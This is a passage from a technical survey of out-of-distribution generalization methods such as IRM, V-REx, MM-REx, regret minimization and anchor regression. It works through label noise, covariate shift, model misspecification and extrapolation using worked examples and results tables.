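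The names of the two halves are confusing. Arjovsky and colleagues call the label noise "homoskedastic" (of constant variance) where its variance is e² and "heteroskedastic" where it is 1, which is the opposite of what the words mean. Krueger and colleagues use the same abbreviations but describe the "heteroskedastic" problems as those in which the label noise varies. Their results fit this description, since V-REx does well on the "homoskedastic" problems and badly on the others, as the derivation predicts. The definitions in the IRM paper are therefore almost certainly swapped. Statisticians also use "heteroskedastic" for noise that varies with the input, which is a separate problem, so the table instead states which noise changes between environments.

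The table gives the mean squared error of the learned weights, averaged over seven trials, for the problems without a hidden variable. The correct weights on X₂ are zero. The last column gives results for a variant of V-REx that subtracts the variance of Y from each risk.

| Noise that changes | Inputs | Weights on | IRM | V-REx | V-REx with Var(Y) subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In X₂ | Unscrambled | X₁ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.82 |
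| In X₂ | Unscrambled | X₂ | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.42 |
| In X₂ | Scrambled | X₁ | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.92 |
| In X₂ | Scrambled | X₂ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| In the label | Unscrambled | X₁ | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.77 |
| In the label | Unscrambled | X₂ | 0.10 | 19.2 | 1.04 |
| In the label | Scrambled | X₁ | 0.039 | 7.76 | 0.86 |
| In the label | Scrambled | X₂ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

V-REx is about as good as IRM when only the noise in X₂ differs between environments, with or without a hidden variable. But it has far larger errors when the label noise differs.

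However, the errors differ from those the derivation predicts. An anticausal predictor gives no weight to X₁, so its error on those weights should be about 1 if the true weights come from a standard Gaussian distribution. In the unscrambled problem the error is only 0.039, so V-REx got the causal weights nearly right, but it also put very large weights on X₂. An anticausal predictor can have large weights on X₂ too, because if X₂ is w times Y plus noise, it multiplies X₂ by 1/w, which is huge when w is close to zero. But in the one-dimensional problem, no equal-risk solution combines large weights on X₂ with correct weights on X₁.

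On the scrambled problems, the error on X₂ is zero to three decimal places for every method, even those with large errors on X₁, so it probably reflects how the weights were measured more than how the methods performed. The experiment shows that V-REx fails when label noise differs between environments, but does not confirm that V-REx fails by choosing the anticausal predictor.

Krueger and colleagues compared V-REx with IRM and ERM in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and error. They gave simulated robots a noisy observation of their own state plus a clean copy of part of that state. They multiplied the copy by 1 and 2 in the training environments and by 3 at test time, which made it informative but unreliable. V-REx did better than both other methods on two tasks, over ten runs each. Noise varies naturally in such tasks, and they had expected this variation to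 favor IRM, so they conclude that V-REx's robustness to covariate shift mattered more. Without a measurement of how much the noise differed, the result does not show that V-REx can tolerate a large difference.

### Subtracting a baseline

If noisy environments have higher risks that no model can reduce, an obvious fix is to subtract a baseline from each environment's risk before comparing them. The variance of Y, which is the risk of always predicting the mean, is convenient because it requires no model. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* traces the use of this baseline in robust regression to Meinshausen and Bühlmann in 2015.

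In the three-variable problem the variance of Y is v₁ + v_Y. The causal predictor has a risk of v_Y, so after the subtraction it has −v₁. The label noise has dropped out, and the adjusted risks are equal if v₁ is the same in every environment. If v₁ differs, the repair replaces one unwanted difference with another:

| Predictor | Risk minus Var(Y), only v_Y changes from 10 to 20 | Risk minus Var(Y), s changes from 10 to 20 |
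|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| X₁ | −10 and −10 | −10 and −20 |
| X₂ | −19 and −29 | −19 and −39 |

In the middle column, where v₁ is fixed at 10, the adjusted V-REx works as intended. It rejects X₂ and selects X₁ over the zero predictor because X₁ has the lower risk. IRM wrongly selects X₂ − 0.113X₁ in this case. In the last column, where IRM succeeds, the adjusted V-REx rejects both X₁ and X₂. The best predictors it accepts are zero and 2X₁, each with risks of 20 and 40.

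Krueger and colleagues report that the subtraction "did not work" and that it also hurt performance on the problems V-REx had solved before. The drop in performance helps explain the failure, because it implies that the spread of X₁ varied between environments. The label noise in those problems is constant, so if the spread of X₁ had been constant too, Var(Y) would have been the same in every environment and subtracting it would have changed nothing.

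If the baseline grows with e², as the noise in X₂ does, equal adjusted risks require (a + b − 1)² + b² = 1. The causal predictor does not satisfy this equation, and the lowest-risk predictor that does uses X₂ alone, so the baseline causes the failure it was meant to fix. With true weights of about 1, this predictor's errors would be about 1 on both sets of weights, not far from the reported 0.82 and 1.42 on the unscrambled problem.

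### The penalty near zero

The derivation so far describes where V-REx ends up when its penalty dominates. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, examine the other end, where a model has barely begun to use a feature. They borrow their method from Landau's theory of phase transitions in physics, which predicts when a material becomes magnetic by expanding its energy in powers of the magnetization, while the magnetization is still small. Here the small quantity is the weight k on a single feature X. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk in environment e is

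Rₑ = Lₑ − cₑk + ½qₑk²

Lₑ is the null risk, which is the risk of always predicting zero. The signal cₑ is the average of X times Y, and qₑ is the average of X². The V-REx penalty is the variance of these risks across environments:

Var(L) − 2Cov(L, c)k + [Var(c) + Cov(L, q)]k² − Cov(c, q)k³ + ¼Var(q)k⁴

When k is small, the term with the lowest power of k determines whether the penalty discourages using the feature. If every environment has the same null risk, both covariances with L are zero and the leading term is Var(c)k², so the penalty discourages any feature whose signal varies. But if the environments with a higher null risk also have a stronger signal, the leading term is −2Cov(L, c)k, which is negative for a positive weight, so the penalty rewards the model for starting to use the feature.

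In the three-variable problem, L equals s, and the signal is s for X₁ and 2s for X₂. At s = 10 and 20, the leading terms are −50k for X₁ and −100k for X₂, so V-REx encourages using both features, but X₂, the spurious one, twice as strongly. Subtracting Var(Y) removes L from the formula, and the leading terms become +25k² for X₁ and +100k² for X₂. The penalty then discourages using either feature, which is why the adjusted V-REx can end up at zero.

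IRMv1 penalizes the average of (−cₑk + qₑk²)², and L does not appear in it at all.

Wang and colleagues model k as the product of two weights, as in a small neural network, with a standard penalty on large weights (weight decay) that pulls both towards zero. Such a model ignores a feature unless its signal exceeds a threshold. A term proportional to k moves the threshold, while a term proportional to k² only shrinks the weight of a feature already learned. Their theory predicts that V-REx will gradually shrink a spurious feature if null risks are equal, but will make the feature easier to learn if noisier environments also have stronger signals. They confirmed the gradual shrinking in small networks, using environments with equal null risk, but these experiments do not test the case in which label noise differs.

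### Regret and other repairs

The ideal baseline would be the label noise v_Y, but estimating it requires the causal predictor, which is what we are trying to find. Regret instead uses a baseline we can estimate, the risk of the best predictor for each environment. A predictor's regret in an environment is its risk there minus that baseline.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimizing the largest regret instead of the largest risk. They construct two distributions, one without noise and one with a lot of it, and let the learner choose between two functions. The function with the smaller worst-case risk has a regret of up to 0.21, while the other has a regret of at most 0.03. The noisy distribution dominates the worst-case risk, so a learner that minimizes this risk gives up accuracy it could have had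 on the noise-free distribution.

*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) gives an extreme example. If one environment is so noisy that no predictor can be right more than half the time there, a predictor with a 50% error rate in every environment minimizes worst-case risk. Minimizing regret instead selects a predictor that is as good as possible in each environment.

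Two later works show that minimizing the worst-case regret can remove all or nearly all of the noise's effect on the solution. According to *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025), when the model class contains the best predictor for every environment, the minimax-regret solution does not depend on the noise levels and is the same as the solution that minimizes the largest mean squared error on noiseless data. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) studies how to compress data from several sources into a few dimensions. With five simulated sources of unequal noise, minimizing the worst regret gave about the same result as on noiseless data, and a lower worst-case reconstruction error than minimizing that error directly.

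None of this helps against a spurious feature like X₂, because X₂ contains information about the noise in Y. The best predictor from both inputs has a risk of s/(s + 1), or 0.91 and 0.95 in the two environments. Compared with that predictor, the causal predictor has regrets of 9.1 and 19.0, almost the same as its risks. Minimizing the larger regret gives a weight of 0.066 on X₁ and 0.934 on X₂, very close to the ERM solution.

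Arjovsky and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for any fixed baselines, the predictor that minimizes the largest baseline-adjusted risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the original risks. No weighted average of the risks in these two environments leads to the causal predictor, so minimizing the largest regret can't find it either. Using regret corrects for environments that are hard for every model, but it doesn't stop a model from relying on spurious features.

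Other repairs keep the V-REx formula but apply it to a quantity other than the risk. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) penalizes the variance of the derivatives of the risks, since the risks may differ because of irreducible error. Like IRMv1, this removes the noise from the comparison, but the penalty is zero whenever the derivatives are equal, whereas IRMv1's is zero only when the derivatives are zero. In the three-variable problem, the risk of the predictor bX₂ has the derivative 4s(b − 1) + 2b, which at b = 1 is 2 for every s. The anticausal predictor therefore incurs no penalty, and it has a lower risk than the causal one.

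*Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) compares how strongly the predictions correlate with the label in each environment. It was designed for environments with different noise in the features, but we can apply it to label noise. If correlation means the average product of the prediction and Y, it equals v₁ for X₁ and v₁ + v_Y for X₂. If only v_Y changes, the criterion therefore accepts X₁ and rejects X₂. In the original problem v₁ changes too, so it rejects both, like V-REx with the variance of Y subtracted. The usual correlation coefficient also divides by the standard deviations, which would make the value for X₁ depend on v_Y.

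### Is the anticausal predictor the wrong one?

Eastwood and colleagues agree that IRM has the advantage for finding the causes of Y, but they argue that the equal-risk solution is better for reliable performance in new environments, even though it is anticausal. The causal predictor's risk grows without limit as the label noise grows, while the anticausal predictor's risk is always v₂.

The argument has some force because nothing in the training data counts against X₂. Between s = 10 and s = 20, the mechanism that produces X₂ from Y stays exactly the same, and the noise in Y does not. V-REx rests on the premise that test environments will differ in the same ways as the training environments, only more so. If that is true here, X₂ is the feature to trust. Arjovsky and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they set a limit on the label noise and allow any change to X₂:

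| Test environment | Risk of the causal predictor | Risk of the anticausal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| s = 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| s = 10, noise in X₂ has variance 100 | 10 | 100 |
| s = 10, X₂ is always a million | 10 | about 10¹² |

Whether to base the hospitals' model on the blood marker or the dose depends on what might change at the next hospital. If its patients are just a more mixed group, the blood marker is the better guide, and a model based on the dose will make large errors. But a model based on the marker can fail badly if the next hospital's laboratory measures the marker with a different test, and data from hospitals that all used the same test could not have shown this risk.

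## Shifting inputs and a model that cannot fit the true relation (2020 onward)

Hospitals can differ in their inputs alone. Suppose one hospital's patients received low doses of the toxin and another's received high doses, but a given dose does the same harm at both. P(X) then changes while P(Y given X) stays the same, which is covariate shift. This causes little trouble for an invariance penalty if the model can represent the true relation between dose and illness. If it can't, it will learn one relation from the low doses and another from the high ones, and that difference will increase the penalty for using dose.

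### When the model can represent the true relation

For squared error, the risk of a predictor f in environment e has two parts:

Rₑ(f) = Eₑ[Var(Y given X)] + Eₑ[(f(X) − E[Y given X])²]

Under covariate shift, the environments differ only in how often each value of X enters these averages. The predictor f(X) = E[Y given X] makes the squared difference zero, so it has the lowest possible risk in every environment. ERM finds this predictor if it has enough data. IRM finds it too, because the raw input is already a valid representation and no other representation predicts better. In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) gives the same argument for models that predict probabilities. At every input, a wrong distribution has a higher expected loss than the true one, so the true one is best however common each input is. Krueger and colleagues therefore did not expect IRM to improve on ERM under pure covariate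 shift.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, worked out how much data each method needs. They consider N candidate predictors that include the true one, and environments whose inputs have the same support. To come within ν of the lowest risk with probability 1 − δ, these numbers of examples are enough:

ERM: (8L²/ν²) · log(2N/δ)

IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²) · log(4N/δ) and (16M⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ)

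L is the largest possible loss, M is the largest possible derivative of the loss with respect to the fixed multiplier, and ε is the largest penalty that IRM allows. The expression with ε does not grow with N, so for a large model class the only difference is a 4 in place of a 2 inside the logarithm. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, IRM needs about 4% more examples.

This may explain why IRM and ERM scored about the same on DomainBed. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many of its datasets are close to covariate shift, because people labeled the images by looking at them and would give the same picture the same label in any environment. Arjovsky and colleagues had made a similar point about human annotation in 2019. Ahuja and colleagues also offer a second explanation, that photographs and sketches of the same object may have no features in common for IRM to compare.

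The guarantee also depends on the architecture. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) proves that IRMv1 and V-REx learn the stable features in a simple problem with covariate shift. In a graph version of the same problem, where a network combines each node's features with those of its neighbors, both penalties can lead to solutions that use spurious features.

### Four versions of Colored MNIST

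Ahuja and colleagues tested their theory on four versions of Colored MNIST. In each, they trained on two environments and tested on a third in which color is a misleading cue for the label.

The anticausal version is the original benchmark, in which a quarter of the labels are wrong and the color depends on the label.

In the confounded version, the color depends on whether the label is wrong, with one color usually marking correct labels and the other wrong ones. A model that reads the digit and reverses its answer for the second color is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time at test. The hybrid version uses the anticausal rule for 80% of the images and the confounded rule for the rest.

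The covariate-shift version has no wrong labels. The experimenters color each digit at random, then discard most of the images whose color disagrees with the label in the training environments and most of those whose color agrees with it in the test environment. The color therefore matches the label as often as in the original benchmark (90% and 80% in training, 10% at test), but the digit's shape determines the label in every environment, so P(Y given X) never changes.

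| Version | Lowest error from shape alone | ERM, 1,000 images | IRM, 1,000 images | ERM, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | about 0% | 47.3% | 42.8% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Confounded | 25% | 65.2% | 65.6% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Anticausal | 25% | 78.0% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Hybrid | 25% | 65.4% | 67.0% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

The test errors are averages over ten trials. Under covariate shift, the method with the lower error changes as the dataset grows, as the theory predicts. In the other three versions, IRM is much better with 60,000 images, but with 5,000 or fewer the two methods' errors are within two percentage points of each other. On the confounded version, IRM's error is still not far below the 50% expected from random guessing, and Ahuja and colleagues suspect that IRM needs more data.

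The covariate-shift results also show that two methods with the same large-sample limit can both fail on small samples. With 1,000 training images, both methods were wrong on over 40% of the test images, so both must have relied on color. More data corrected this, and the penalty made no clear difference.

### Fitting a curve with straight lines

Suppose the model can only fit straight lines, but the true relation is Y = X² + noise, where the noise has variance 1. X is Gaussian with mean m and variance 1, with m = 1 in one environment and m = 2 in the other.

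Write X as m + Z, where Z has mean zero. Then X² = m² + 2mZ + Z². Z and Z² are uncorrelated, so the best line has slope 2m:

best line = 2mX + 1 − m²

The best-fitting line is 2X in one environment and 4X − 3 in the other. At X = 3, the lines predict 6 and 9, although the mean of Y there is 9 in both environments. Each line has a mean squared error of 3 in its own environment, 1 from noise and 2 from the curvature. ERM with equal amounts of data from each environment gives 3X − 1, which has an error of 4 in both.

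IRM with a linear classifier on top of X rejects X because the best slope has doubled between environments. That would be correct if the effect of X on Y had doubled, but only the distribution of the inputs has changed.

IRMv1 gives a stranger answer. For the predictor a + kX, its derivative is zero in both environments if

a² + 2ak + 2k² − 2a − 4k = 0 (m = 1)

a² + 4ak + 5k² − 5a − 14k = 0 (m = 2)

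Only two lines satisfy both equations. One always predicts zero, and the other is 1.17 − 0.40X. The sloping line has slightly lower risk, so the IRMv1 minimum approaches it as λ grows. The model then predicts a lower Y for a larger X, and at X = 3 it predicts about 0 instead of 9.

Ordinary training might not find this minimum. The summed squared derivatives are 72 at the ERM solution and at least 136 for any line with a slope of 1.5. Gradient descent from the ERM solution with small steps therefore can't reach slopes below 1.5 when λ is large. It stops near 2.86X − 0.44, which predicts better than the minimum does, but only because the optimization failed to reach that minimum.

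Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the dialogue that closes their paper. One character points out that when Y = X² and X is Gaussian with mean zero, the only invariant linear rule always predicts zero, even though X is the only cause. This example understates the harm the penalty does, because with mean zero the best slope is zero in every environment, so ERM would not use X either. With m = 1 and m = 2, ERM makes good use of X, but the penalty stops the model from using it.

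Arjovsky and colleagues also expect IRM to tolerate mild misspecification, because its solution changes smoothly with the data. Whether it does depends on the penalty weight λ. Let Y = X + 0.1X² + noise in the same two environments, and fit lines through the origin. The best slopes, 1.20 and 1.28, differ only slightly, but once λ exceeds about 80, the IRMv1 objective is lowest at a slope near zero. Their sample code weighted the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the prediction error. For low-capacity models, in their paper's dialogue, they recommend using cross-validation to lower the penalty and falling back on ERM. That keeps X in the model, but it also brings back whatever spurious features ERM would use.

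V-REx does not penalize the ERM line in this example, because the line's risk is 4 in both environments. The risks match only because there are two environments and they have the same spread. If we add a third with m = 3, the ERM line becomes 4X − 2.33 and has errors of 7.1, 3.4 and 7.1. A large V-REx penalty raises the line to 4X − 0.5, which equalizes the errors by increasing all three to 9.25. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx cannot distinguish underfitting from noise in the data.

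They also give a case in which equalizing risks helps a limited model. The model must guess whether an input is type A or type B but cannot tell them apart. Suppose that mistaking A for B gives a loss of 4, that the opposite mistake gives a loss of 1, and that 30% and 50% of the inputs in the two environments are type A. ERM always guesses A, so its risks are 0.7 and 0.5, but its risk is 1 if every future input is type B. V-REx guesses A 80% of the time, and its risk is 0.8 for any mix of inputs. Here, the penalty protects against a shift in the inputs but raises the risk in training.

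### An effect that passes the linear test

A spurious feature can take the place of the rejected cause. Add a feature X₂ = Y + noise to the quadratic example, and let the noise have mean 2 and variance 7 in the first environment and mean 5 and variance 19 in the second. These are also the mean and variance of Y in each environment. The best lines are then:

| Input to the regression | Best line, m = 1 | Best line, m = 2 | Mean squared errors |
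|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2X | 4X − 3 | 3 and 3 |
| X₂ | 0.5X₂ | 0.5X₂ | 3.5 and 9.5 |
| X² | X² | X² | 1 and 1 |

If the model can use only X and X₂, only X₂ passes IRM's test. X fails, as does any linear combination of the two. A constant also fails because the mean of Y rises from 2 to 5. IRM with a linear classifier and an intercept therefore predicts 0.5X₂. If a new laboratory's readings of X₂ are 20 units higher, every prediction will be off by another 10.

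Adding X² to the inputs solves the problem. The regression on X² has the same coefficients in both environments and a lower error than the one on X₂. A regression on both X² and X₂ would be more accurate still, but its weight on X₂ is 1/8 in one environment and 1/20 in the other, so IRM rejects it and selects the regression on X² alone.

The noise in X₂ was chosen to make its line exactly stable, which would rarely happen in real data. But a penalty of finite weight can favor the spurious feature even if its line only varies less than the causal one's. This becomes more likely as the inputs move further apart, because the slope on X changes by twice the distance between the means. The advice to seek diverse environments assumes that the model can fit them all. If the model is misspecified, more diverse inputs make the true cause look less stable.

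### The statistical background

Statisticians knew long before IRM that a fitted line depends on where the inputs lie. In *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, White (1980) treated the line as an approximation to an unknown curve and derived standard errors for it that remain valid when the true relation is curved.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, asked how to fit a model on one distribution of inputs for use on another. Equal weights on the examples are best if the model is correct. If it is misspecified and there is plenty of data, the best weight for each example is the ratio of the two input densities. With a moderate sample, the best weights lie between these two choices, because weighting by the ratio reduces bias but adds variance.

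*Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) states that when the mean of Y given X is fixed, the coefficients of the best linear fit depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if that mean is nonlinear. Two studies with the same variables and the same model can therefore report different coefficients without contradicting each other. Researchers who pool such studies call the differences "parameter heterogeneity", and Buja and colleagues warn that they may come from different inputs combined with a misspecified model. An invariance penalty on a linear model measures the same heterogeneity and penalizes the feature for it.

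*Models as Approximations II* (2016) turned this into a general definition. A fitted quantity, such as a slope, is well specified if it doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs. By this definition, the slope on X in the quadratic example is misspecified and the slope on X² is not.

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) defines invariance in causal inference as the distribution of Y given the chosen variables, not the slope, staying the same across environments. X meets this requirement in the quadratic example and fails only when a linear model replaces the conditional distribution.

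### Causes that nobody measured

An omitted cause can have the same effect, however flexible the model is. Suppose patients differ in their sensitivity H to the toxin, and Y = H·X + noise. H is independent of the dose X and averages 1 at one hospital and 2 at the other. If the hospitals record H, this is covariate shift, because P(Y given X and H) is the same at both. If they don't, the mean of Y given X is X at one hospital and 2X at the other, and no single function of X can match both.

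An omitted cause can also affect the fitted slope if it is correlated with the dose. Suppose Y = X + H + noise, where X is the dose and H is the omitted cause. If hospitals give sicker patients different doses, the slope on X includes part of the effect of H, and the size of that part depends on each hospital's dosing policy.

Krueger and colleagues rule out this problem in their theorems by assuming that the data include every cause of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues included a hidden variable in half of their synthetic problems, as a form of misspecification, and IRM still recovered nearly the right weights. However, leaving out the hidden variable in those problems does not make the relation between X₁ and Y unstable. In the equations that Ahuja and colleagues give for them, the hidden variable and the independent part of X₁ have equal variances within each environment, so the slope of the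 hidden variable on X₁ is the same in every environment.

Rejecting X may be the right decision for prediction here, because the relation between dose and illness differs between the hospitals when the patients' sensitivity is unknown. The only mistake would be to conclude that the dose is not a cause.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is a richer model class, such as one that includes X². But a modeler who doesn't know which terms are missing must add many, and each gives the model another way to fit the training environments using spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues extend their guarantee for IRM from linear relations to polynomials of degree p in n inputs, but the number of environments required grows in proportion to nᵖ. With ten inputs, nᵖ is 10 for linear relations and 100 for quadratic ones. With a neural network, the modeler doesn't have to choose terms, but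 the network can learn to recognize the environment from its inputs and fit each environment separately.

Another option is to keep the representation simple and allow a nonlinear classifier. With Φ(X) = X, the classifier w(X) = X² is optimal in both environments, so IRM accepts X. A nonlinear classifier would also expose X₂ in the example above, because the mean of Y given X₂ follows a different curve in each environment even though the best-fitting lines are the same. Arjovsky and colleagues expected richer classifiers to rule out more spurious predictors with fewer environments, but they left designing such penalties to future work. IRMv1 uses a single fixed multiplier, so it doesn't compare these curves. Statistical tests can, but they need enough data at each input, and Patel's simulations showed how often such tests reject the true causes when the inputs shift strongly.

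Reweighting changes the data rather than the model. If we weight the examples in the second environment by e^(1.5 − X), the ratio of the two input densities, the weighted inputs have the same distribution as those in the first. The best line is then 2X in both environments, so the penalty no longer discourages using X.

But the weights reduce the effective sample size. When the input means are one standard deviation apart, 1,000 weighted examples carry about as much information as 368 unweighted ones. At two standard deviations the figure is 18, and at three it is less than one. These figures assume that we know the densities. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* notes that estimating two densities and dividing them tends to work poorly, so it looks for ways to estimate the ratio directly. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) uses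 only the density of the stable features.

Reweighting also makes the line stable without making it accurate. The line 2X has an error of 8 on the unweighted data from the second environment, while the best line for that environment has an error of 3.

A related method weights the samples to remove correlations between inputs. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, show that in a misspecified linear model, strongly correlated inputs can inflate the errors in the coefficients. They reduce the correlations before fitting the model, while Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, learn the weights and the regression together. Both papers report more stable predictions when the test distribution changes. Removing the correlations can stop a linear model from using one input to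 compensate for curvature in another, but it doesn't make the relation linear. In the quadratic example, X is the only input, so there is nothing to decorrelate and the slopes remain 2 and 4.

### Telling misspecification from a real change

When the slopes differ between two environments, the definition of Buja and colleagues suggests a test, which is to reweight the inputs of one environment to resemble those of the other. If both environments share one curve, the slope in the first moves from 2 to 4 and matches the second. If the mechanism has changed, so that Y is 2X plus noise in the first environment and 4X − 3 plus noise in the second, the slope in the first stays at 2 under any weights.

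The test needs inputs that overlap. If the standard deviation of X is 0.1 instead of 1, the best slopes are still 2 and 4, but the two sets of inputs are ten standard deviations apart, so no reweighting can make their distributions match. The residuals within each environment won't reveal the curve either. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, and here the curvature adds only 0.0002 to a noise variance of 1. Two different lines fit the data as well as one curve does, and choosing between them requires an assumption about the shape of the relation.

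Overlap is harder to check when there are many inputs. Buja and colleagues warn that differences in the joint distribution of the inputs can be almost impossible to detect from summaries of each variable. They also cite a result that, with many inputs, the residuals tend to match the model's assumptions whatever the true errors are, so a misspecified model can pass the standard checks.

Even with perfect overlap and unlimited data, the test can't distinguish a changed mechanism from an omitted cause. In the example with unmeasured sensitivity, reweighting the doses leaves the slopes at 1 and 2, exactly as if the toxin had become twice as harmful at the second hospital. Telling these apart would require measuring the patients' sensitivity.

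## Test conditions outside the training range (2020 onward)

A new hospital can differ from the training hospitals in the same way they differ from each other, but by more. For example, the blood marker may be slightly less informative in one training hospital than in another, and much less informative at the new one. The new hospital may also treat patients who received doses that no training hospital recorded. Comparing the training hospitals can help with the first problem, because their differences suggest what a larger difference would look like. It can't show what happens at unrecorded doses unless we also assume something about how dose relates to illness.

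### Negative weights on the training risks

V-REx is the simpler of two objectives in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. The other, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), makes the extrapolation explicit. It builds on a standard method that minimizes the largest training risk. That method also covers every mixture of the training environments, because the risk of a mixture is a weighted average of their risks. MM-REx keeps the rule that the weights add up to 1 but lets them be negative, down to a limit λₘᵢₙ:

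MM-REx objective = max Σₑ λₑRₑ(f), over all weights with Σₑ λₑ = 1 and every λₑ ≥ λₘᵢₙ

The maximum puts the lowest allowed weight on every environment except the one with the highest risk. With m environments, this gives

(1 − mλₘᵢₙ) · maxₑ Rₑ(f) + λₘᵢₙ · Σₑ Rₑ(f)

In the cows and camels example, the background rule is wrong 20% of the time in one country and 10% in the other. Suppose a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. The objective then compares the two rules as follows:

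| λₘᵢₙ | Weights on the two countries | Background rule | Shape rule | Implied share of animals on their usual background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% |
| −7 | 8 and −7 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 10% |
| −9 | 10 and −9 | 1.10 | 0.25 | −10% |

When the weight is below −0.5, the objective favors shape. At −7, the implied country has the same 10% agreement as the test environment of Colored MNIST. On that benchmark, Krueger and colleagues report a test accuracy of 66.1% for MM-REx, compared with 22.3% for minimizing the larger training risk.

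For a negative λₘᵢₙ, the objective can also be written as

maxₑ Rₑ + |λₘᵢₙ| · Σₑ (largest risk − Rₑ)

The second term is the total gap between the largest risk and the others. As λₘᵢₙ goes to minus infinity, any gap makes the objective infinite, so only predictors with equal risks keep it finite. With two environments, the objective is the average risk plus a multiple of the absolute difference between the risks. V-REx squares that difference instead, which makes the gradients smoother. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable and more effective.

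The last row of the table describes an impossible country, where −10% of the animals stand on their usual background and the rule is wrong 110% of the time. The formula still returns a number because risk is linear in the probabilities. Krueger and colleagues give another example with two binary inputs and four training environments. Depending on the environment, the first input equals 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9. At λₘᵢₙ = −½, one of the combinations that MM-REx considers gives the second input a probability of −0.7 of equaling 1. They left open how such negative probabilities affect the solution.

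The negative probabilities cause no problem in the three-variable problem of Arjovsky and colleagues, because the risk of a linear predictor depends only on variances, which are linear in s. With s = 10 and 20 and λₘᵢₙ = −2, the implied density is three times the second environment's density minus twice the first's, which is negative where all the noise terms are near zero. MM-REx still minimizes the risk of a genuine environment with s = 40. This raises the weight on X₂ to 0.976, which is right if s keeps growing and wrong if s falls or the mechanism of X₂ changes.

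### Shifts of limited size

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, protect against larger shifts without requiring equal risks. Their method needs an anchor A, a variable that causes differences in the data but that none of the other variables affect, such as a label for the hospital. It splits each prediction error into the part that a linear regression on A can predict and the rest:

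minimize E[(part of the error not predicted by A)²] + γ · E[(part predicted by A)²]

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes errors that differ systematically between hospitals.

Their own example shows when the causal predictor is too cautious. In terms of the toxin, let A be +1 at one hospital and −1 at the other, with equally many patients. An unmeasured trait H raises both the dose and the illness:

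X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

H and both noises are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The causal slope is 1, but ordinary least squares gives 5/3 because a high dose is also a sign of a high H. The predictor bX misses Y by

(1 − b) · A + (3 − b) · H + (1 − b) · (noise in X) + (noise in Y)

so the anchor objective is

1 + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + γ(1 − b)²

and its minimum is at b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ). If a new hospital shifts the dose by t, its risk is the same expression with t² in place of γ. Minimizing the objective with γ = 5 therefore minimizes the worst risk over all shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24 times the training shift.

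| Shift t in the dose | Least squares, b = 1.67 | Anchor regression with γ = 5, b = 1.29 | Causal predictor, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

The causal predictor has the same risk at every shift, but its risk is lower than anchor regression's only if the shift exceeds 3.46. If we know no hospital will shift the dose that far, we lose accuracy by using the causal predictor to protect against shifts that won't occur.

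Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general result for linear models. The anchor objective equals the worst risk over shifts in the same directions as those A caused in the training data and up to √γ times as large. A may act on the inputs, the label or hidden variables.

IRMv1 and V-REx would not improve on least squares here. The two hospitals are mirror images, so the least-squares predictor has the same risk and a zero IRMv1 derivative at both. Unrestricted IRM would exclude the dose, because the best predictions are 2X − 1 at one hospital and 2X + 1 at the other. Anchor regression uses the sign of the average error at each hospital, which is lost when the errors are squared.

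However, the causal predictor is the right choice if one of the possible test environments is a trial that assigns doses at random. The dose then contains no information about H, and the risk of bX is 5 + (1 − b)² · E[X²], which is lowest at b = 1. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that the causal function has the lowest worst-case risk if at least one possible test environment removes the dependence between the inputs and the hidden causes. It also proves that a non-causal predictor optimized for one set of shifts can do worse than the causal one on a larger set, as in the last row of the table.

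The direction of the shift also matters. Suppose the new hospital keeps the same dosing policy, but its patients' H is 2 higher on average. With A = 0, the risks are 10.3 for least squares, 15.8 for anchor regression and 21 for the causal predictor. The two methods that protect against shifts in the dose therefore predict worse than least squares when H shifts. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, A acts on H during training, and the causal predictor has a higher error than both least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

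### When a negative weight gives a real worst case

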